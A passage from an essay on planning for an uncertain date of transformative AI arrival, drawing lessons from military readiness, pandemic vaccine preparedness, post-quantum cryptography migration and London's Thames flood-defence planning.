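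Ord worries that when a warning names a year and that year passes without the predicted event, the public may dismiss the people who gave the warning, and perhaps everyone associated with them. He expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

A reader raised the same problem in the comments on Ord's Forethought essay, and would have preferred a later year so that the public couldn't dismiss the whole warning so soon. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that the group chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time he moved it to 2028, the draft was nearly final and changing the date would have been a lot of work. The co-author thinks a scenario can reasonably use any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of a forecast, as long as the writers are open about it.

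Another commenter argued that a public warning should cover serious risks that may come sooner than people expect, even if they are less than 50% likely. That seems to justify mentioning 2027, but not making it the title. Ord suggests saying in ordinary conversation that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Someone who says this in 2026 won't lose credibility if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2028.

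In case AI comes late, Ord advises people to be slower to compromise their values for whoever currently runs the leading companies and governments, and to spend less time on daily AI news. These habits do little harm if AI arrives early, unless compromising was the only way to influence the company that builds it.

### Who should work on what

Ord doesn't want every person to prepare for every date. He would have individuals specialise while the whole field covers each period. Two people with the same forecast can then reasonably do different work, since someone with a senior post at an AI company can affect decisions next month and a school pupil can't. Some kinds of work also suit particular dates:

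| Work | Arrival date it suits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Improving an AI company's internal policies | Very early | Staff can change them quickly, and today's leading companies may not stay in front |
| Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques | Early | Today's techniques will still be relevant |
| US government policy | Any | The United States is likely to matter throughout |
| Supporting candidates for state or junior national office | 2035 or later | They need time to reach more powerful posts |
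| Outreach to school and college students | 2035 or later | They need time to train and gain experience |
| Building an AI safety community in China | 2035 or later | It takes many years, and China is more likely to lead by then |

The entry for US policy suggests that some planners can avoid the argument about leverage. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced models until it is safe to continue, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most changes in forecasts shouldn't affect anyone who has a strong intervention. A plan that every small revision can upset is "probably too finicky" to work on. This is good advice for a campaign that would ask for the same law under any forecast, but it doesn't help a student choosing between a job and a degree or a funder deciding how much to spend this year.

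A field of specialists still needs someone to check that it covers every period, and people disagree about how well it does so now. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society give early arrival too little weight. He suspects that AI safety professionals may have moved from hedging against early arrival to betting on it, though he admits that nobody can easily see everything they work on. In Multiplier's piece, Levin is less worried, since he isn't sure the field's current split is far from his own split of 44, 24, 19 and 13%.

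A commenter on Ord's Forethought essay thinks the field is badly prepared for early arrival. He says many researchers study problems other than alignment because they assume they have decades, and he has seen almost no reports on how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. A field can employ many people who expect early arrival and still have no plan for it, so counting researchers by the arrival date they expect could be misleading. It would be better to ask what each project could deliver by the end of 2027, and what would still be useful in 2035.

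The right split also changes as people act on it. Neglect is one reason to give early arrival more weight, and that reason weakens with each person who moves to work aimed at early arrival. A multiplier of 3 might be right for somebody choosing a job today but too high after a thousand others have followed the same advice. Career advisers and large funders are in the best position to notice this, because they influence many choices at once. Greenblatt wants most people to focus on early arrival but has also written that the field puts too little into community building, which is slow work. If career advisers repeated only the advice about early arrival, they could move even the field's best community builders into short-term work on safeguards.

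## How do armed forces and vaccine makers stay ready for an event with no date?

Armed forces have argued for generations about how to divide spending between preparing for an early emergency and preparing for a late one. Vaccine makers have faced much the same choice since COVID-19. A government doesn't know when it will next have to fight a war or contain a new virus, and in most years it does neither. Both fields therefore have a record of what happens to such plans when the event takes a long time to come, which AI planners lack.

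### Ready for when, for what, and of what

In *Military Readiness* (1995), the political scientist Richard Betts distinguishes operational readiness from structural readiness. Operational readiness is the ability to fight at once, which takes trained crews, working equipment and spare parts. Structural readiness is the number of organised units a country has, including those that would need time to prepare for combat. The two compete for the same money. Betts also discusses mobilisation readiness, the plans and arrangements that shorten the time a country needs to rebuild a large military after letting it shrink.

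Suppose a government has a budget of 100 units a year. A fully ready brigade costs 1 unit, while a reserve brigade costs a quarter as much but needs six months to prepare.

| Share of budget spent on ready brigades | Brigades on day one | Brigades after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 80 | 160 |
| 40% | 40 | 280 |
| 0% | 0 | 400 |

If 40 brigades can hold off an attack for six months, the government should pay for 40 and put everything else into reserves, but if the enemy could win within a month, the reserves are useless. Betts therefore asks when a force must be ready, what it must be ready for, and which parts of it must be ready. A country may need only a few specific units to be ready tomorrow.

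A former head of the command that supplies the US Navy's forces complains in War on the Rocks' *Get Real on Military Readiness* that people treat readiness as a yes-or-no matter. He defines it as a relationship between the objective and the time available to build the forces for it.

According to Betts, for most of American history US forces were unready for the wars they had to fight and suffered damaging defeats in the early battles. The country tried to keep them highly ready in peacetime only during the Cold War, and even then it didn't always succeed. In the "hollow force" of the 1970s, some warships couldn't leave port because they lacked spare parts and experienced crews, a problem that anyone counting ships would have missed.

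The Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that poor readiness was only one cause of that episode, and that the episode may support keeping different units at different levels of readiness. The table also supports mixed levels, as long as the reserves can be ready in six months. If a third of them lack crews or parts, the government that bought 40 ready brigades has 200 ready after six months instead of 280.

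Too much readiness can also do harm. SIWPS's *Richard Betts Military Readiness cited in War on the Rocks* reports that in 2021 the heads of the US Air Force and Marine Corps argued that the existing approach to readiness favoured "legacy capabilities for yesterday's missions". Money that keeps an old aircraft ready to fly this week can't pay for its replacement, and much of the value of that spending on fuel, parts and training doesn't carry over when the aircraft retires.

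### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919, nine months after the First World War ended, the British Cabinet told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that the Empire would fight no great war for ten years and would need no expeditionary force (an army to send overseas). According to Peden (2009), in *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939*, the purpose was to help the chancellor, the finance minister, make the cuts he needed to balance his budget.

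In 1928 Winston Churchill, then chancellor, persuaded the Cabinet to restart the rule's ten-year period each day until ministers formally cancelled the assumption. If the period had been fixed from 1919, planners in 1928 would have had to prepare for a possible war the following year. The daily restart let them assume that war was always ten years away, so they could keep putting off work with a lead time of eight years.

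Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that nobody could say at any given moment that war was impossible for the next ten years. He thought it "most dangerous" to suggest that Britain could be nine and a half years away from being prepared. If the chance of a great war is even 2% a year, the chance of one within ten years is 18%, which planners following the rule had to treat as zero.

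Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, wanted to abolish the rule in 1931, but his foreign secretary kept it in place. Japan's attacks on Manchuria and Shanghai then strengthened opposition to the rule among the Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed forces, and the Cabinet dropped it on 23 March 1932. The Cabinet added that this decision did not justify higher defence spending, because Britain was in the Great Depression.

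The cancellation was in effect a trigger with no planned response. The Cabinet did not consider its first programme for repairing the armed forces' deficiencies until May to July 1934, more than two years later, according to the chapter dates in Gibbs's official history, *Grand Strategy*. The Political Quarterly draws a close parallel with a more recent British government, which openly accepted a "window of vulnerability" and could only hope that nobody would test it. The journal also describes the 2010 defence review, which assumed that Britain would enter no new conflicts before 2020, as a variation of the Ten Year Rule.

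The rule was a fairly accurate forecast. The Second World War began in September 1939, so a prediction of ten more years of peace would have been correct on any day from August 1919 until September 1929, and wrong only for the last two and a half of the rule's twelve and a half years. A planner checking its record in 1929 would have found no mistakes, which is a good reason not to rely on a record of quiet years when deciding whether to prepare.

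### How much harm did the rule do?

British defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million in 1921–22 and £102 million in 1932. About 87% of the fall came in the first two years, when Britain was demobilising after a world war, though critics often blame the Ten Year Rule for all of it. The rule didn't initially cut spending as far as the Treasury wanted. In 1919 the government set a target of £135 million for a normal year, but the estimate for 1921–22 was £193 million.

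*Treasury Control, the Ten Year Rule and British Service Policies, 1919-1924* (Ferris, 1987) found that the rule had little effect on the armed forces' policies before 1924. Historians had previously seen it as the basis of Treasury control over the forces throughout the period. *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule* (Bell, 2010) accepts that the Treasury used the rule as a real weapon from about 1925, but argues that its impact even then was more modest than most historians have thought. It also says that Churchill did not instigate the rule in 1919 and wasn't responsible for its effects after he left office in 1929.

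Prospect's *Myths of appeasement* (2006) goes further and denies that Britain disarmed at all. Adjusted for falling prices, defence spending hardly changed between 1924 and 1934. In 1935 the British navy was roughly equal to the American navy and clearly larger than the Japanese one.

The head of the navy, Sir Frederick Field, had given a very different account in April 1931. He warned that if the fleet sailed east to defend the Empire, too few ships would remain to protect Britain and its trade. Field wanted a bigger budget, so he had a reason to sound alarmed. But both accounts can be true, because the navy could outmatch any single European rival and still be too small for wars in Europe and Asia at the same time.

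Everyone seems to agree that the army was weak. The rule is harder to blame for that, because Gibbs describes a strategy of staying out of continental Europe that lasted until a few months before the war. In the winter of 1937–38, more than five years after dropping the rule, ministers decided to restrict the army's role.

Peden warns against judging the policies of the 1920s, when no pressing danger was in sight, by what came later. The rule probably did most of its harm between 1929 and 1934, when first the rule and then the slow response to its cancellation delayed work that needed many years. Britain still kept much of its ability to expand arms production. Private arms firms employed at least 38,000 people before rearmament, according to Prospect, and in 1940 Britain built about 50% more aircraft than Germany. It could not have done this if those firms had closed in the 1920s, however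 much money it found in 1934.

### Shadow factories

In 1935 the British government devised a plan to use the car industry to build more aircraft. Car firms would provide skilled people at every level to run additional factories alongside, or "in the shadow of", their own civilian operations. Herbert Austin, the car manufacturer, headed the project, and the government set up a directorate for aircraft production in March 1936.

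The scheme relied on skills from civilian work. Making cars for sale kept managers and engineers in practice at mass production, at no expense to the defence budget. The government still had to pay for the extra capacity and give the firms time to learn about aircraft.

They needed that time. The factory at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham, struggled at first under car industry management, and aircraft manufacturers had to take it over before it became one of the largest aircraft producers of the war. Its early problems suggest that planners should count a converted factory as ready only once it has made the product, and that the government was wise to start four years before the war. The Chiefs of Staff had been planning since 1934 to be ready by 1939, although Peden notes that the wider policy was meant to deter an attack indefinitely. With a target year, planners could schedule the factories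 even though nobody knew when war would come.

### Why the first COVID-19 vaccines came so fast

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. On 16 March, 65 days later, a volunteer in Seattle received the first trial dose of a vaccine made by the American company Moderna. On 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published, the United Kingdom authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. It was the first authorisation based on a full-scale trial, although Russia had registered a vaccine in August before testing it on large numbers of people.

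Both were mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Researchers had spent decades making this possible. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of RNA's building blocks stopped it from setting off a harmful immune reaction. In 2017 scientists studying MERS, a different coronavirus, described two small changes that hold the virus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Vaccine designers could make the same changes to the new virus's spike protein within days of reading the virus's genetic sequence.

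This work carried over to COVID-19, which didn't exist yet, because the viruses were related and the manufacturing method was general. It was also cheap. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) puts research funding for H5N1 bird flu at about $50 million in 2024 and says SARS and MERS received similar amounts before the pandemic. COVID-19 research received $1.5 billion in 2024 alone.

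Vaccine makers now try to build this kind of head start deliberately. One method is a platform technology, a production process that can be used to make vaccines for many diseases. The manufacturer changes only the part specific to the virus, and regulators can reuse much of what they already know about the process. Another is a prototype vaccine, which is developed for a known member of a virus family so that researchers can adapt it if a related virus starts to spread. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines against epidemics, has projects involving 13 virus families. It has also assessed how ready each platform is and found that none suits every kind of outbreak.

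### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a pandemic threat. A vaccine counts as available once a regulator has authorised emergency use and manufacturers are prepared to produce it at scale. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress, says that years of preparation make this speed possible. In January 2026 it judged that the target was still out of reach in many areas.

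The COVID-19 dates show why. Getting from the virus's genetic sequence to the first trial dose took 65 of the 326 days, and testing, review and preparing to manufacture took the other 261. A team that repeated the 65-day start would have 35 days left of the 100, and the three weeks between the Pfizer vaccine's two doses would use 21 of them. The vaccine's main trial also enrolled about 43,000 people and had to wait until 170 of them fell ill with COVID-19.

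(The clock matters as well. In different places the Secretariat starts it when someone identifies the threat or when the World Health Organization declares an international emergency. The latter came on 30 January 2020, which would cut the 326 days to 307.)

So better platforms alone can't meet the target. To authorise a vaccine in 100 days, regulators would probably have to rely on substitutes for a large trial, such as safety data from other vaccines on the same platform and antibody levels known to predict protection. The Secretariat reports that scientists widely accept few such predictors and agreed on no new ones in the past year. Nor did anyone make new use of the US procedure that allows approval based on animal data when human trials aren't feasible. The stage that took longest in 2020 is therefore among those with the least progress.

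Standing trial networks can save time by keeping staff and sites in place between outbreaks. Ethics committees and regulators also approve a general trial design in advance, and researchers add the details of the disease later. African networks that began with Ebola and COVID-19 have already switched to mpox. Routine work on other diseases keeps such sites open, but many still lack steady funding. Capacity is also uneven. South Africa hosted 407 of the 429 trials counted in southern Africa.

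Researchers can't measure whether a vaccine prevents a disease that nobody is catching, so some trials have to wait for an outbreak. One Ebola drug trial ended early because the outbreak was fading. Across the diseases that the Secretariat tracks, ten vaccines entered the first stage of testing in the latest annual count, but only one entered the last stage, for mpox, which was spreading at the time. A prototype library can therefore fill up with vaccines that have passed early safety tests and gone no further. These vaccines are still useful because they can go straight into a larger trial when an outbreak begins. But Hantaan virus, which represents another priority family, has no approved product and nothing in human trials.

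### A reserve factory that wasn't ready

In 2012 the US government chose a plant in Baltimore, run by Emergent BioSolutions, as one of three centres that would produce vaccines in an emergency. In May 2020 it gave Emergent a $628 million contract to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. The contract required the company to keep its reserved capacity "in a state of readiness".

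Emergent's plant wasn't ready. Government inspectors found in April 2020 that employees lacked training in their particular jobs and that the areas meant to prevent contamination and mix-ups were deficient. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis prepared for Democratic committee leaders in Congress, describes what followed. Emergent hired temporary workers, most of whom had little or no pharmaceutical experience. AstraZeneca sent its own staff to help with contamination in November 2020 and concluded that poor cleaning was partly to blame. In March 2021 Emergent told the government that it had contaminated millions of doses, and production stopped from April to July.

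About 240 million doses made before the stoppage were wasted because of quality problems, and another 60 million expired in quarantine. Regulators released more than 180 million. More batches were rejected after production resumed, and by August 2022 the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) put the total waste at 525 million doses. Much of this was vaccine ingredient not yet put into vials. Emergent disputes part of the account. A spokesperson told Good Morning America that the company and Johnson & Johnson had themselves reported the single contaminated batch to regulators, but that doesn't explain the other losses.

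The plant lacked experience of commercial production, which suggests that it may never have been ready, rather than that its readiness decayed. The warships of the 1970s are a better example of decay. Planners can address both problems in much the same way, by using the reserve for real work before the emergency and continuing to use it.

To work out how often a team should practise, suppose its readiness halves with every year it goes without practice, and a full exercise restores it to 100%. Because the emergency could come on any day, average readiness between exercises matters more than readiness straight after one. Suppose also that each exercise costs as much as 5 points of average readiness are worth.

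| Time between exercises | Average readiness | Readiness just before the next exercise | Average minus yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 92% | 84% | 72 |
| 6 months | 85% | 71% | 75 |
| 1 year | 72% | 50% | 67 |
| 2 years | 54% | 25% | 52 |

With these invented numbers, an exercise every six months is best, and one every two years leaves the team at about half strength on a typical day. Exercises this frequent are expensive for a vaccine factory, so several countries prefer plants that have a regular product to make. Japan is building facilities that, like the shadow factories, can change what they make in an emergency. By 2028 they should be able to switch from ordinary biological medicines to vaccines. A laboratory in Singapore does early-stage research between outbreaks and can turn to emergency production during one. Neither has yet faced a pandemic, and the first switch may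 go badly, as it did at Castle Bromwich.

### Who pays in the quiet years?

Research funding for COVID-19 fell by 18% in the 2024 financial year, and funding for the other priority diseases fell by 29%, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. Funding for MERS vaccines fell by 44%, although earlier research on MERS had helped so much in 2020. All three experimental MERS treatments the Secretariat counted have become inactive. Vaccine funding as a whole fell by only 8%, and funding for platforms rose by 21%.

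Research on diseases with less outbreak activity tends to depend more on a single government. The United States provided all the 2024 funding counted for MERS and Marburg virus, and 97% for Lassa fever. For mpox and H5N1, which both had active outbreaks, industry contributed more than the US government. Companies can expect customers during an outbreak but have little reason to fund research in the years before it.

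That made the next change in US policy unusually important. In May 2025 the US health department revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for a Moderna bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August it announced it was winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. It cancelled some, removed the mRNA work from others and rejected proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi, Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) reports. The department let some final-stage contracts finish but said it would start no new mRNA projects, according to ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025). The Secretariat thinks the $500 million is probably the most the contracts could have paid, so the actual loss may be smaller.

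The department said that mRNA vaccines don't work well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, called the decision "just wrong" in AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025) and said it could leave the country vulnerable in a future pandemic. Protection against infection does fade within months, but protection against severe illness lasts longer, and in the first year of a pandemic, how soon a vaccine is available may matter more than how long it works. Other platforms might fill part of the gap, though mRNA is the one that produced a trial dose in 65 days.

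American support would be hard to replace quickly. The United States accounts for 72% of the mRNA candidates in human trials, and as of January 2026 the Secretariat saw no other government stepping in. Britain, France and Germany were cutting their own global health budgets, partly to pay for defence. A World Health Organization programme has passed mRNA technology to 11 partners in poorer countries, but they will need products to make between pandemics to keep their skills.

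The Secretariat closes in March 2027. In its January report, it was still asking governments to agree on who would keep measuring readiness after that.

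## How do cryptographers and flood planners invest against an unknown deadline?

Armed forces and vaccine makers prepare to move quickly once an emergency starts. Cryptographers and flood planners have to work backwards from an unknown deadline instead, because replacing the world's encryption or London's flood defences takes decades.

### Why a future computer threatens today's secrets

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. RSA, one of the main methods, is safe only because ordinary computers can't factor a very large number into its two primes. Much of today's cybersecurity depends on this problem being hard, according to ISACA's *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World*. A large quantum computer could solve it with a procedure that Peter Shor published in 1994.

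The same idea can factor 15. Dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, and then the same four again. The cycle length is 4, half of that is 2, and 2² is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the cycle length, but a quantum computer could find it quickly. A similar procedure breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other main public-key method.

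An attacker can record encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer can decrypt them, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". No quantum computer known to the public can do this yet, but upgrading the encryption later doesn't protect messages already recorded. Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity specialist quoted in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*, pointed out that policymakers often pay for better security only after an incident, and said, "If we do that in this case, we lose."

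### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems protecting long-term secrets need to migrate well before large quantum computers exist. The rule that carries his name, as Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* gives it, uses three lengths of time:

- X is how long the data must stay secret.
- Y is how long it takes to migrate to encryption that a quantum computer can't break.
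- Z is how long it will be until such a computer exists.

If X + Y > Z, it is already too late for some of the data.

Suppose the data must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 7, and the computer arrives in 15. Since 10 + 7 = 17, the organisation is two years late. Messages sent in the first five years of the migration are safe, because they no longer need to be secret by year 15. Those sent in the last two years are exposed, since a message sent on the final day needs protection until year 17. If the data must stay secret for 25 years, everything sent during the migration is exposed, along with anything attackers recorded in the previous ten years.

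Z is a probability distribution. In April 2015 Mosca gave a 1 in 7 chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key method by 2026, and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031. An organisation whose X and Y added up to 11 years therefore had a 1 in 7 chance of being too late, and one whose total was 16 years had an even chance. Apparently no such break has happened. If nothing else had changed his view, he would now give a 5 in 12 chance, or 42%, of a break by 2031.

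The table uses an invented forecast with a constant hazard rate and a 50% chance of arrival within 15 years. It also assumes attackers record everything. The last two columns count only messages sent during the migration.

| Data must stay secret for | Chance some is exposed, 7-year migration | The same, 3-year migration | Expected years of exposed messages, 7-year migration | The same, 3-year migration |
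|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 31% | 17% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | 54% | 45% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 25 years | 77% | 73% | 5.1 | 2.1 |

Migrating faster protects an average of three years' worth of messages for an organisation with 25-year secrets, compared with one year's worth for an organisation with 1-year secrets. The inequality doesn't measure this benefit. It only tests whether some data will be lost, and for the organisation with 25-year secrets, hurrying lowers that chance only from 77% to 73%. Being too late to protect some data is therefore a reason to migrate faster, and the organisations most likely to be late can protect the most messages by doing so.

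For digital signatures, which show who issued a message or software update, X is usually close to zero because a forger must have the quantum computer at the time of the forgery. The migration therefore only has to finish before the computer exists.

### Protection that doesn't depend on the date

Hybrid key exchange lets an organisation start using new methods before it fully trusts them. Two computers run an old key exchange and a new one, then combine the results into a single key, so an attacker has to break both exchanges to read the message. NIST, the US standards institute, compares this to two padlocks on one door, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

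The old method will fail if a large quantum computer arrives, while the new one might have a flaw that mathematicians haven't had time to find. The hybrid fails only if both methods do, so if those risks were independent, at 50% and 5% over the life of the data, it would have a 2.5% chance of failing. It is at least as safe as the old method alone, so an organisation that adopts it early loses only some computing time and engineering effort.

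The other precaution is to make algorithms easy to replace, which cryptographers call crypto-agility. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* describes a layer of software between a company's applications and its encryption. Applications send data to this layer, and a central policy sets which algorithm encrypts it. When an algorithm fails, the security team changes the policy instead of rewriting every application. This is option value in the earlier sense, and it also shortens Y for the next migration. Crypto-agility doesn't help much with ageing equipment that has the old algorithm built in.

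### Standards and deadlines

In August 2024, NIST issued its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. One covers key exchange and two cover signatures. Most other encryption can stay because NIST believes its approved symmetric methods, in which both sides already share a key, remain strong enough at 128 bits of security or more. On 27 October 2026, NIST published the final timetable for retiring the old public-key methods. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) gives that timetable and the separate deadlines for sensitive federal systems.

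| Date | Target |
|---|---|
| 2029 | Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare finish their own migrations |
| End of 2030 | The most sensitive US federal systems use the new key exchange |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates the old methods, so users may keep them only at their own risk |
| End of 2031 | The most sensitive US federal systems use the new signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows the old methods |

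Past cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years from a finished standard to full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. At that pace, the standards finished in 2024 would reach full use between 2034 and 2044. The 2030 deadline allows about six years, which supports NIST's warning that the dates "leave little margin".

Evidence on the migration's progress is mixed. A security executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *Shrinking PQC timeline highlights immediate risk to data security* said hybrids were spreading across browsers and core internet infrastructure, but much of the industry was still in transition. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, IBM and Meta have begun putting the new algorithms into products. A consultant told Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* that several large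 organisations were doing more "quantum signalling" than real work. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office found that federal agencies had not prepared adequately and, for example, had not found all their vulnerable systems. That audit is better evidence than the companies' announcements, because a company can announce a rollout long before finishing it.

### How the estimates moved

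The deadlines moved earlier partly because estimates of the resources needed for the attack fell. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that a quantum computer would need 20 million qubits, its basic units, to break a standard RSA key in eight hours. In May 2025, Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* lowered the qubit estimate to under a million.

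*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026), by a team led by Google, estimates that fewer than half a million qubits could break a common elliptic-curve key in minutes. A different design, called Pinnacle, might break RSA with fewer than 100,000. But the Google-led team points out that this would take nearly a month and need qubits with many more connections than usual, so the team considers its own larger machine more feasible.

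The largest existing quantum computers listed in *Quantum Horizon* (2026) have about 1,200 physical qubits, roughly one four-hundredth of what the elliptic-curve attack needs. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. The gap looks smaller in logical qubits, with up to 96 demonstrated and about 1,200 needed, but those 1,200 would have to stay accurate through tens of millions of operations.

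Better algorithms reduced the number of qubits thought necessary to break RSA, without any change in hardware. In 2019, a plan to start migrating when someone built a million-qubit machine would have looked cautious, because breaking RSA was thought to require twenty times as many qubits. By 2025, the estimate had fallen so far that the same plan would have started the migration only once a machine was already big enough to break RSA.

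Organisations that kept reviewing the estimates did better. Google set its 2029 target in March 2026, citing progress in hardware, error correction and factoring estimates, according to Computer Weekly's *Google targets 2029 for post-quantum cyber readiness*. In June a US executive order gave the most sensitive federal systems the 2030 and 2031 deadlines, ahead of the general target of 2035. The standards were two years old by then, so agencies could start installing them. The British Cabinet had no comparable programme ready when it dropped the Ten Year Rule in 1932.

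### Adaptive pathways

Flood planners know fairly well what a higher sea will do, but not when the sea will reach a given height. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to plan for this. The planner sets out a vision of the future, commits to some short-term actions, and decides in advance how to choose later ones.

Each action stops working once conditions change enough. A sea wall might protect a town only until the water has risen 50 centimetres, whatever year that happens. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call this threshold an adaptation tipping point. They draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, which shows where a planner can switch from one action to another before the first stops working.

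A hypothetical town shows how this separates the decision of what to build from the decision of when to build it. The town can build a sea wall that works for up to 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, and its next option, a tidal barrier, takes 30 years to build. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, the wall lasts 100 years and work on the barrier has to start by year 70. At 10 millimetres a year, the wall lasts 50 years and work has to start by year 20. The town can build the same wall today in either case, provided that it keeps the barrier site free and monitors the sea level.

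### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has used this approach since 2012. Walls, embankments and gates along the Thames protect about 1.42 million people, and the Thames Barrier closes when a very high tide threatens to overflow the walls upstream. A major change to these defences takes 20 to 30 years, according to GIZ (2024), the German development agency. The barrier opened in 1984, 31 years after the disastrous flood of 1953.

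The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, checks ten indicators for its Thames Estuary plan every five years, including sea level, the state of the walls and the number of barrier closures. It updates the whole plan every ten years. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's monitoring report for the first such update, explains that the agency keeps the planned height of each defence and changes only the date by which London needs it.

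Frequent barrier closures are a problem because engineers can't maintain the gates while they are in use. The agency's limit is an average of 50 closures a year. Higher walls upstream would let more tides pass safely, so the barrier could close less often and remain reliable for longer.

In 2023 the agency published the results of its first full review in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*:

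| Part of the plan | Original plan | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time needed to plan the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Choose what replaces or upgrades the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have that choice in operation | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Options for the barrier | Two favourites | All still open |

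The upstream deadline moved after Brand, Haigh and their colleagues simulated how often the Thames Barrier would have to close (*Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*). Their model included tidal cycles and storm surges as well as average sea level.

Downstream, the deadline is still 2040, but planning now has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035 because the agency had underestimated how long its own work would take. The date of the barrier decision changed for a similar reason. The original schedule left 20 years for planning, approval and construction, and the new one leaves 30. Planners who review only the threat would miss errors like these.

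Even 30 years may not be enough. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, relayed a Financial Times report that officials had told ministers London might need a new flood barrier between 2050 and 2060. Building one could take up to 30 years. If it took that long, work would have to start between 2020 and 2030, and a decision made in 2040 would come 10 to 20 years late.

The same report projects that closures will reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the new deadline for raising the upstream walls. It puts the cost of a new barrier at £20 billion or more, while the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* gives £16.2 billion for the entire plan from 2023 to 2100. The two figures may use different price bases. The agency says publicly only that it is assessing its options. If the officials are right, the plan's reviews have been good at detecting wrong deadlines,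 but London still has to build the defences in time.

### A method for long lead times

Cryptographers and flood planners have arrived at much the same procedure:

1. **Act now where nobody can make up for a delay later.** Organisations with long-lived secrets change their key exchange first, because they can't take back what attackers have recorded. Flood planners secure riverside land before developers build on it.
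2. **Buy cheap options.** A company can list where it uses encryption, install hybrids and make its algorithms replaceable. London can study several barrier designs without paying for any of them.
3. **Set triggers earlier than the lead time requires.** The margin has to cover the gap between reviews and the time it takes to decide.
4. **Review the threat, the lead time and the triggers themselves.**

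The third step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a barrier takes 30 years and officials check the sea level every five. The sea could pass the trigger just after a check, so they need 35 years of warning even if they decide at the next one. Around the Thames, sea level rose by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate, they would need to set the trigger about 13 centimetres below the level at which the defences become inadequate.

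But the rise is accelerating. If it averages 8 millimetres a year after the trigger, a trigger 13 centimetres below the limit gives only 16 years of warning. A trigger set for the faster rate would be 28 centimetres below the limit. If the sea then kept to the slower rate, the officials would start about 43 years earlier than necessary. They can reduce the cost of that mistake by using two triggers, an early one for planning and land and a later one for construction.

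Organisations that use encryption need warning equal to the time their data must stay secret (X) plus the time they need to migrate to new encryption (Y). An organisation with 10-year secrets and a 7-year migration needs 17 years' warning, so an announcement that a code-breaking quantum computer has been finished would come too late.

### Where there is no warning

Sea level is unusually easy to plan around because it changes slowly and anyone can measure it, but the rise may speed up. A study led by Britain's Met Office and the University of Bristol projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026). In the study's "reasonable worst-case scenario", where ice sheets become unstable, the rise exceeds 15 metres by 2300. That averages about 55 millimetres a year, which would use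 up a 28-centimetre margin in about five years.

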